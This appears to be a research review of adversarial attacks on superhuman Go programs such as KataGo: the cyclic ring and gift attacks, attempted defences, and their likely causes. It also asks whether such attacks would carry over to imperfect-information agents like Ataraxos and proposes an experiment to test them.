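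Search relies on the same network that misjudges the ring, so it has to look far enough ahead to reach the capture. The adversary learned to make this harder. Against KataGo with less search, the ring could no longer be saved an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. Against KataGo with ten million visits, that rose to 8.4 moves. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions where it had made its losing mistake with a million, it still chose a losing move in all five.

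Training this adversary took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo but less than 2% as many games, because each game used a lot of compute to run KataGo with heavy search. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's training compute, won 94% of games against KataGo with the passing rule at 4,096 visits.

### Why it matters that amateurs beat the adversary

An opponent could also beat KataGo by being better at Go, for instance through longer training or deeper search, but Wang and colleagues did not want to count that as an attack. They therefore looked for non-transitivity, a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors: the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human players, and human players beat the adversary. Such a cycle suggests that the adversary has found a specific weakness instead of playing better in general.

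One of the researchers, a novice, beat both adversaries. The cyclic adversary played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, and was ranked at about the level of a beginner. It was at some disadvantage in these games because it predicted its opponents' moves as if it were playing KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since the adversaries often failed even against other versions of KataGo.

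Their results conflict with an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) that games such as Go become more transitive as players improve. If that held for all opponents, a player as weak as the adversary would have few ways to beat an agent trained to a high level by self-play. A much weaker network from early in KataGo's training also did better against some versions of the adversary than the strongest network did. The team's expert thought the early network did not detect the trap either, but often made unnecessary defensive moves that happened to save its stones.

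The adversary's win rate would be a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability even if the adversary were better at Go. The amateurs' wins against the adversary also show that KataGo loses to play that is bad by ordinary standards.

### Other programs and human attackers

The cyclic adversary was trained only against KataGo, but it also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the adversary was still predicting KataGo's moves rather than those of its actual opponent.

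People adapted the attack more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's game records and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was the strongest on KGS at the time. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. KataGo and Leela Zero with 100,000 visits lost to him as well. Other players later used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

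A human attacker needs neither access to the program's network nor millions of practice games. Someone could therefore find a weakness in a program they can run freely and then exploit it in a similar program they cannot run freely.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network, even when the network used just 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

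Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks with this defence and two other defences. Each time, they trained new adversaries against the finished program:

- **Seeded positions.** KataGo's official training continued to start some games from cyclic positions, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues attacked the networks of December 2023 and May 2024.
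- **Repeated adversarial training.** They took the KataGo network from 2022 and alternated between training it to resist the latest adversary and training a new adversary to beat it, for nine rounds. In the defence phases, 18% of the games were against the adversary.
- **A transformer.** They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, and trained it from scratch through self-play.

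The table's last column gives the compute used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the compute used to train the program it attacked.

| Defence | Program's visits | New attack | Win rate | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | 512 | gift | 91% | 6% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | cyclic | 65% | 13% |
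| Seeded positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | cyclic | 27% | 13% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | cyclic | 75% | 9% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | cyclic | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | 512 | cyclic, new adversary | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | 4,096 | cyclic, last adversary of the series | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | 65,536 | cyclic, last adversary of the series | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | cyclic | 78% | 467% |

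The gift attack was new. It exploits Go's ban on moves that recreate an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary arranges the stones so that KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but here it can't because that would repeat an earlier position. The adversary can then rescue a group that had seemed dead. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks forbidden moves. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, records a March 2024 game in which Pelrine himself beat the December 2023 network, which was playing without search.

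Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newer cyclic attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network made a larger, longer ring than before. Adapting it from the May 2023 adversary took only 293 more days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.7% of the compute used to train the network it attacked.

Nine rounds of training produced a program that beat all the adversaries it had trained against, as long as it used at least a little search. A new adversary still beat it at 512 visits of search, but won only 4% of games at 4,096. The last adversary in the series did better against heavy search. This defence made attacks harder without preventing them, and it appears to have weakened the program's ordinary play, since the original 2022 network won 66% of games against it. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist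 them.

The figure of 467% for the transformer is misleading on its own, because the transformer had relatively little training and the adversary's compute includes the whole original attack on KataGo. The extra training against the transformer used 73% as much compute as training the transformer did. Even the original adversary, which had never faced the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

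### What causes the weakness

Wang and colleagues showed that the ring itself misleads the network. They took positions with a ring and changed one or two stones to break it, in ways that hardly affected who was winning or the best move. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and changed positions very differently.

One proposed cause is the convolutional network, which processes the board by repeatedly combining information from neighbouring points. Wu suggested that it may learn a local shortcut for judging whether a group is safe, such as adding up liberties by passing a count from stone to stone. This works for most groups, but in a ring the count could come back round and include the same liberties twice.

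The transformer can compare distant points directly, yet it had the same weakness, so convolutional networks are not the only ones vulnerable. The cause could still be a learned shortcut, since a transformer could learn one too. Tseng and colleagues note that a much deeper transformer might avoid the problem. Their program was also weaker than KataGo, and they estimate that it needed 32,768 visits to reach the level of the best humans.

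Self-play is another possible cause, because all the vulnerable programs probably learned in much the same way. Rings are rare in normal games, and a program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot, so neither side learns to build the trap or escape it. The transformer also learned entirely from its own games, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of self-play from those of neural networks in general.

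However, too little exploration cannot be the whole explanation, because the networks also generalise badly from the examples they are given. The program trained for nine rounds learned to handle the many captured rings in its training games, but it still misjudged rings with a different size, position or interior. People find these variations equally easy to defend against, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring. Both teams suggest trying other training methods, including CFR and the method behind DeepNash, but neither tested them.

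### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The May 2024 network appears to be the latest for which anyone has published measured results of an attack. KataGo was still being trained in May 2026, according to its release notes. Later networks have had two more years of training, so they may resist the known attacks better. However, the networks of December 2023 and May 2024 also resisted the original attack, and both lost to new adversaries. It is unknown whether new adversaries would also beat the current networks.

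KataGo's strength in ordinary play was tested again in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in an exhibition match. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin received a two-stone handicap and had studied the program for months. By one estimate, he began the deciding game 18.5 points ahead, with a 99% chance of winning. He won it by 11.5 points through calm territorial play, and the newspaper mentions no trap of the kind the adversaries set. Shin said he was not confident he could beat KataGo consistently even with two extra stones, whereas Pelrine had beaten an older KataGo-based program after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

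## Whether the Go attack carries over to imperfect-information agents

Both teams that attacked KataGo suggested that programs trained by other methods might be harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues point to CFR, the regularised self-play behind DeepNash, and methods such as PSRO that train an agent against a population of opponents. They note that CFR struggles with very large games, but that regularisation has worked in Stratego, whose game tree is 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's. Tseng and colleagues make similar suggestions. Neither team tested the idea by training a Go program in any of these ways.

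The attack on KataGo used an adversary trained to beat it, but the developers of the strongest imperfect-information agents have mostly tested them in other ways. Sokota and colleagues evaluated Ataraxos in matches against people and other programs, without training an adversary against it, and DeepNash's developers also relied on matches. In poker, researchers have used local best response against several programs, and DREAM's developers trained an opponent against their own agent in flop hold'em. These results don't show how well an attack as large as the one on KataGo would work, so any judgement of these agents' robustness has to rest on indirect evidence.

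### Which assumptions each agent breaks

A simple argument says that these agents should be safe: they approach a Nash equilibrium, and no opponent can beat an equilibrium policy on average. The argument relies on six assumptions:

- The game has two players.
- It is zero-sum.
- The players have perfect recall.
- The agent trained on the real game, not on an abstraction or a variant.
- Its estimates are accurate in every situation that an opponent can bring about.
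- Training continued for long enough.

KataGo meets the first four conditions. Go has an unexploitable policy, just as poker does, and idealised forms of self-play provably converge to one. KataGo lost because it approximated that policy very poorly in a few kinds of position. Agents for imperfect-information games also have to approximate an unexploitable policy.

The theorems that bound the exploitability of programs such as DeepStack and ReBeL depend on the network's largest error. Nobody can measure that error in a large game, and an adversary looks for the largest error it can reach. When KataGo estimates a 99% chance of winning just before it loses a ring of stones, its estimate is 0.98 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the true value is −1, so the error is 1.98. With an error that large, a bound of this kind does not rule out any level of exploitability.

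| Agent | Assumptions it breaks |
|---|---|
| KataGo | accurate estimates, enough training |
| Cepheus (limit hold'em) | none that matters, since researchers measured its exploitability exactly |
| Libratus | real game (it used an abstraction in the early rounds), accurate estimates |
| DeepStack and ReBeL | real game (they considered few bet sizes), accurate estimates |
| Pluribus | two players, real game, accurate estimates |
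| DeepNash | perfect recall, accurate estimates, enough training |
| Ataraxos in Stratego | perfect recall, real game (it trained with a different draw rule), accurate estimates, enough training |
| Ataraxos in dou dizhu | two players, perfect recall, accurate estimates, enough training |

Ataraxos receives the last 32 moves of a Stratego game as exact input. Earlier play is summarised only by a fixed set of features, such as whether a piece has ever threatened a revealed captain. The network therefore cannot distinguish a piece that did this once before those 32 moves from one that did it ten times. Its policy is still a valid Stratego strategy with a definite exploitability, but theorems that assume perfect recall do not show that this exploitability is low.

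The draw rule is a smaller mismatch. In training, a game ended in a draw after 100 moves without a battle, but the website that hosted the match against Pim Niemeijer allows 200. The network receives the elapsed fraction of the limit as an input, so 60 moves without a battle gave an input of 0.6 in training but give 0.3 in a real game. Sokota and colleagues found that training with the shorter limit gave better results even in games with the longer one. However, training never included more than 100 moves without a battle, so an adversary could look for weaknesses in longer stretches.

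Dou dizhu is a card game in which one player, the landlord, competes against two cooperating peasants. Sokota and colleagues built a version of Ataraxos for it that beat the previous best program, PerfectDou, by an average score of 0.199 over 10,000 deals, with each program playing both roles. The two peasants win or lose together, but neither sees the other's cards, so they are not equivalent to a single player with perfect recall and the usual guarantee does not apply. Training an adversary as the landlord against the frozen peasants could still show how much they can lose.

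### How randomising and regularisation could help

The cyclic attack on KataGo depends on the program ignoring a threat for a long time. In the game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo had about 57 turns between the start of the encirclement and the loss of the ring. If it had had a 2% chance of making a saving move on each turn, it would have rescued the ring in 68% of such games. Hidden-information games require agents to randomise, which makes them harder to lead through a long plan.

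This protection is limited, because a good policy randomises only among moves with about the same estimated value. A program that evaluates its stones as almost certainly safe gives defensive moves a low value, so it is unlikely to choose one. Randomising can also produce blunders, which is why DeepNash's developers removed its least likely moves.

Regularisation might also help because a penalty for moving away from a uniform magnet keeps apparently bad moves in use during training, so the agent learns to respond to them. Once learning settles, a move whose value is d below that of the best move is less likely to be played by a factor of e^(d/α), where α is the penalty weight, if the magnet gives both moves the same probability. At Ataraxos's initial penalty weight of 0.05, a move that lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point (d = 0.02) is still 67% as likely as the best move.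 At the final weight of 0.002, it is about 22,000 times less likely. The agent therefore encounters such moves mainly early in training, when both sides play badly, and may later forget how to punish them.

Even a strong penalty rarely produces a long, coordinated plan, because it encourages exploration of single moves rather than whole strategies. Suppose a trap needs 20 particular moves, and the agent makes each with a probability of 30% when it has the chance. The whole sequence would then come up about once in 29 billion games, while Ataraxos trained on 163 million. Many sequences may lead to the same trap, so this calculation can understate how often traps arise.

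### Unfamiliar positions and mistaken beliefs

Stratego also has far more positions than any agent can visit. Ataraxos made only 208 billion moves in training, so it relies on its network to generalise. Tseng and colleagues found that a Go network can train on many captured rings and still misjudge a ring of a different shape. This is a failure to generalise, and none of the equilibrium methods directly changes how networks generalise.

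Beating earlier versions of itself is weak evidence that an agent is hard to exploit. Sokota and colleagues saved 22 versions of Ataraxos at regular intervals during training and played them against each other for at least 2,000 games per pair. Later versions generally beat earlier ones, so training did not cycle through the same strategies. However, all 22 versions come from the same training run and may share the same weaknesses. In Go, Wang and colleagues found that an attack trained on the final KataGo network also worked against a network from partway through training, but not against a much earlier one. KataGo had acquired this weakness during training while improving steadily by ordinary measures.

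Hidden information adds a source of error that Go lacks. Ataraxos's search depends on a belief network that Sokota and colleagues trained only on games between copies of the final agent. To help it cope with unusual opponents, they used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Dropout can make predictions less brittle, but it gives the network no examples of what an adversary making a given pattern of moves would be hiding.

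Suppose that in self-play, a certain aggressive advance comes from a high-ranking piece 80% of the time. An adversary could use only weak pieces for this advance, and the belief network would still predict a strong one. If Ataraxos played an exact equilibrium, the adversary would gain nothing, because the agent's responses would already balance the risk of a bluff against the risk of a real threat. Bluffing more often gains nothing against the equilibrium policy in Kuhn poker for the same reason. Where training has not achieved this balance, the adversary can profit repeatedly from the same false belief.

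One experiment shows that such assumptions matter. Sokota and colleagues trained a version of Ataraxos whose starting arrangements were completely random. It improved much less, which they attribute partly to the arrangements themselves and partly to the bad assumptions the move network learned about its opponents' pieces. The problem should be smaller for the finished agent, because its arrangements are varied and sensible, but an adversary could choose arrangements that Ataraxos would almost never produce.

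Researchers can also look for weaknesses without training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a program that searches for starting situations in which an agent for a football video game does much worse than a reference policy. The program divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball, keeps the worst situation found in each cell, and alters these to find worse ones. One weakness it found involved the offside rule. In Stratego, a weakness found this way would not by itself show that an opponent could exploit the agent, because starting in the middle of a game requires an assumption about what each player believes, and an opponent might never be able to reach the situation against the real agent.

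### Training against a population of opponents

In self-play, an agent's only opponent shares its blind spots. Population methods such as PSRO address this by training the agent against many different opponents. The developers of the StarCraft program AlphaStar used a league of agents. Both Go teams also cite *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, a 2022 workshop paper by Czempin and Gleave, as a promising approach. Wang and colleagues expect such methods to need more computing power than self-play.

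Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of adversarial training, which comes close to a test. In each round, the program's training data included games against all the earlier adversaries, so by the end it had learned from a population of nine adversaries. It usually beat all of them, but at moderate amounts of search it lost most games to a new adversary.

This result does not rule out population training, because the nine adversaries were closely related. Each started from the previous one, and all captured rings. The defence worked against familiar versions of the attack but failed against a new one, so the population's variety seems to matter more than its size. PSRO adds variety in principle, but it needs a good best response in every round. With short training runs, it was uncompetitive in most of the mid-sized games Rudolph and colleagues studied.

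To defend against specialists, a training population also needs to keep opponents that beat the current agent, even if they lose to everyone else. AlphaExploitem, the poker agent from Murgoci and colleagues, trains partly against a league of its highest-rated past versions. Such a league would probably discard adversaries like the ones that beat KataGo, which lose to amateurs and would get low ratings against ordinary players. AlphaExploitem also trains against older versions of itself and hand-written weak players, but Murgoci and colleagues included these so that the agent could learn to exploit them.

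### The risk in exploiting weak opponents

Tseng and colleagues suggest another defence: letting the program update itself while an adversary is learning to exploit it. A frozen agent repeats its mistakes, whereas Libratus's developers repaired its strategy overnight. Adapting to opponents also lets an agent win more from weak ones. But an opponent can influence an agent that adapts, which can make the agent exploitable again.

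A best response to one opponent is usually easy for another to beat. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent could play rock until the agent always responds with paper, then switch to scissors and win back the points it gave up while teaching the agent a false pattern.

Restricted Nash response limits this risk by preparing for both kinds of opponent at once. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, explain it as a game with two copies. With probability p, the agent faces a fixed model of its opponent. Otherwise it faces an opponent who knows the agent's policy and plays a best response. The agent does not know which copy it is in, and an equilibrium of the combined game gives its policy. The table shows the result in rock-paper-scissors for a model that always plays rock:

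| Probability p of facing the model | Agent's rock, paper, scissors | Average win against the model | Average loss to a best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| above 2/3 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent can gain 2/3 against the model by accepting a possible loss of 1/3, but gaining the remaining 1/3 requires accepting another 2/3 of possible loss. Milec and colleagues cite earlier work showing that varying p produces the best available trade-offs between gain and exploitability.

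A short argument bounds the risk. The agent could always use an equilibrium policy, which earns at least the value of the game in both copies. Its chosen policy must do at least as well on average, so p × gain − (1 − p) × exploitability cannot be negative. Exploitability is therefore at most

gain × p / (1 − p)

where gain is what the agent earns from the model above the value of the game. At p = 0.1, the agent risks at most a ninth of what it hopes to gain. The bound requires an exact solution, which a program with a neural network or a limited search does not have.

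Data-biased response gives more weight to the opponent model at decisions where the agent has seen the opponent play more often. Ganzfried and Sandholm's safe exploitation lets the agent risk only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes. This would work in Kuhn poker against someone who always folds, because that player loses steadily to equilibrium play. Against the "maniac", who bets too often with a jack, equilibrium play gains nothing, so the agent would have nothing to risk.

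In large games, programs search only a few moves ahead and usually assume that the opponent plays well after that, so they miss the opponent's later mistakes. Milec and colleagues instead let each player choose from a short list of policies at the end of the search, much as Pluribus does. They then replace the opponent's list with a model of the opponent, so the search accounts for all the mistakes the model predicts. In poker and Battleship, this more than doubled the winnings against opponents who made mistakes beyond the search limit. The method assumes that a model is already available, so it does not have to learn one from an opponent who may be deceiving it.

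The evidence of safety is weaker for agents that do learn about their opponents during play. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) presents one such agent for Leduc hold'em. In training, the agent copies the best response against very weak opponents, and a mix of the best response and equilibrium play against stronger ones. Caen and colleagues tested it on 12 new opponents, made by biasing an equilibrium policy towards habits such as calling too often. It won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than equilibrium play did. Most of this gain came from one extremely aggressive opponent, and without that opponent the average falls to 0.041. Against a player who called slightly too often, it did 0.171 big blinds per hand worse than equilibrium play, probably because it bluffed too much.

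Against an equilibrium opponent, StratFormer did 0.050 big blinds per hand worse than equilibrium play. This test cannot establish the near-equilibrium safety that Caen and colleagues attribute to the agent, because a strategy that loses little to an equilibrium opponent can still be highly exploitable, as with the maniac in Kuhn poker.

Murgoci and colleagues also tested AlphaExploitem's safety by playing it against an equilibrium policy. In Leduc, AlphaExploitem won 1.10 big blinds per hand from the weak opponents it had trained with, but only 0.54 when the researchers hid earlier hands from it. About half its winnings therefore depended on what it had learned about each opponent, which a deceptive opponent could manipulate. One new opponent in Kuhn poker switched between two styles every 50 hands, but the schedule was fixed and not designed to mislead. A better test would train an adversary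 over whole sessions, so it could learn when to change its style.

### Why a 97% win rate is the wrong yardstick

A strong attack can win almost every game of Go because the game involves no luck, but in poker even perfect play against a very poor player loses many hands. In Kuhn poker, a best response to the maniac always wins with a king, always loses with a jack and wins half the time with a queen. Its win rate is therefore exactly 50%, which doesn't reveal the maniac's weakness, even though it wins more chips per winning hand than it loses per losing hand.

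Evaluations of an attack on a poker program should therefore measure average winnings over enough hands to distinguish them from luck. In limit hold'em, the standard deviation of a single hand is about 5 big blinds. An adversary with a true advantage of 135 mbb/g, the exploitability of the best 2010 competition program, needs about 5,500 hands for its average winnings to be two standard errors above zero. With an advantage of 1 mbb/g, it needs about 100 million hands.

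Stratego deals no cards and counts only wins, losses and draws, so a win rate is more informative than in poker. But both players still randomise, and an attacker has to guess where the flag is. Sokota and colleagues say competent Stratego players therefore beat top players more often than in chess. Ataraxos won 97 to 99 of 100 games against each of five older programs, so very lopsided results are possible against weak play. Against a strong agent, a much smaller margin would matter. An adversary that scored 60%, counting draws as half a win, would show that the agent's exploitability is at least 0.2 on a scale where 1 means losing every game.

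### How to test Ataraxos

Ataraxos is a good target for an attack because it is strong and cheap to train, and its code is public. If the trained networks were not available, a research group could train new ones for less than $8,000. Training the two playing networks took 112 H100-days (days of computing on one H100 processor). The main cyclic attack on KataGo used 14% of the compute used to train its victim. For Ataraxos, the same share would be about 16 H100-days, or roughly $1,000.

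The experiment could run as follows:

1. Freeze Ataraxos's networks and search settings, and let the adversary query the networks without seeing hidden pieces or random draws.
2. Train the adversary as in Go, from a random network and against progressively stronger versions of Ataraxos.
3. Give the adversary a belief network as well. Ataraxos's own belief network already predicts where Ataraxos hides its pieces, so the attacker could copy it and retrain it on the new games.
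4. Stop training, then play new games from both seats and report the average score.

The adversary trains against a fixed opponent, so it doesn't need regularisation to prevent cycling, though a bonus for trying varied moves would still help it explore.

Ataraxos's search is the main practical obstacle. It takes about 1.26 seconds per move on an H100, so a game of typical self-play length takes around 13 minutes. The training budget would cover only about 1,700 such games, but could cover about 23 million without search, judging by Ataraxos's own training. The adversary would therefore have to learn mostly against the move network alone. Researchers should report results against both versions, because in Go search stopped the passing attack but not the cyclic one. For the final comparison, 1,000 games against the full version would take about 9 H100-days, and a score of 55% would be about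 three standard errors above an even result.

A first experiment that takes fewer resources could use Ataraxos's own search. When the search is not pulled towards the move network's policy, it finds moves that work only against that network. Playing this unrestrained search against the move network would test whether those moves work as an attack.

A failed attack would be weak evidence of robustness unless the same method had succeeded against other agents. Timbers and colleagues' attacker failed even against chess agents that were far from perfect. Reducing the penalty too quickly in training often made Ataraxos easy to exploit, so researchers could deliberately train such a version and attack it with the same amount of compute. If the adversary beat that version but not Ataraxos itself, the failure would suggest that Ataraxos is more robust. Researchers should also repeat the attack with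 more compute, because Tseng and colleagues measure robustness partly by how much compute a successful attack requires.

If the adversary scored clearly above 50%, the next step would be to look for a non-transitive cycle, as in Go, by testing the adversary against amateurs, older Stratego programs and early versions of Ataraxos. Whatever the results of those matches, its winnings against Ataraxos would be a lower bound on Ataraxos's exploitability. Cycles are also more common in games with hidden information, where even a small imbalance in how often an agent bluffs gives some otherwise poor strategy an advantage, so the size of the winnings matters more than whether a cycle exists.
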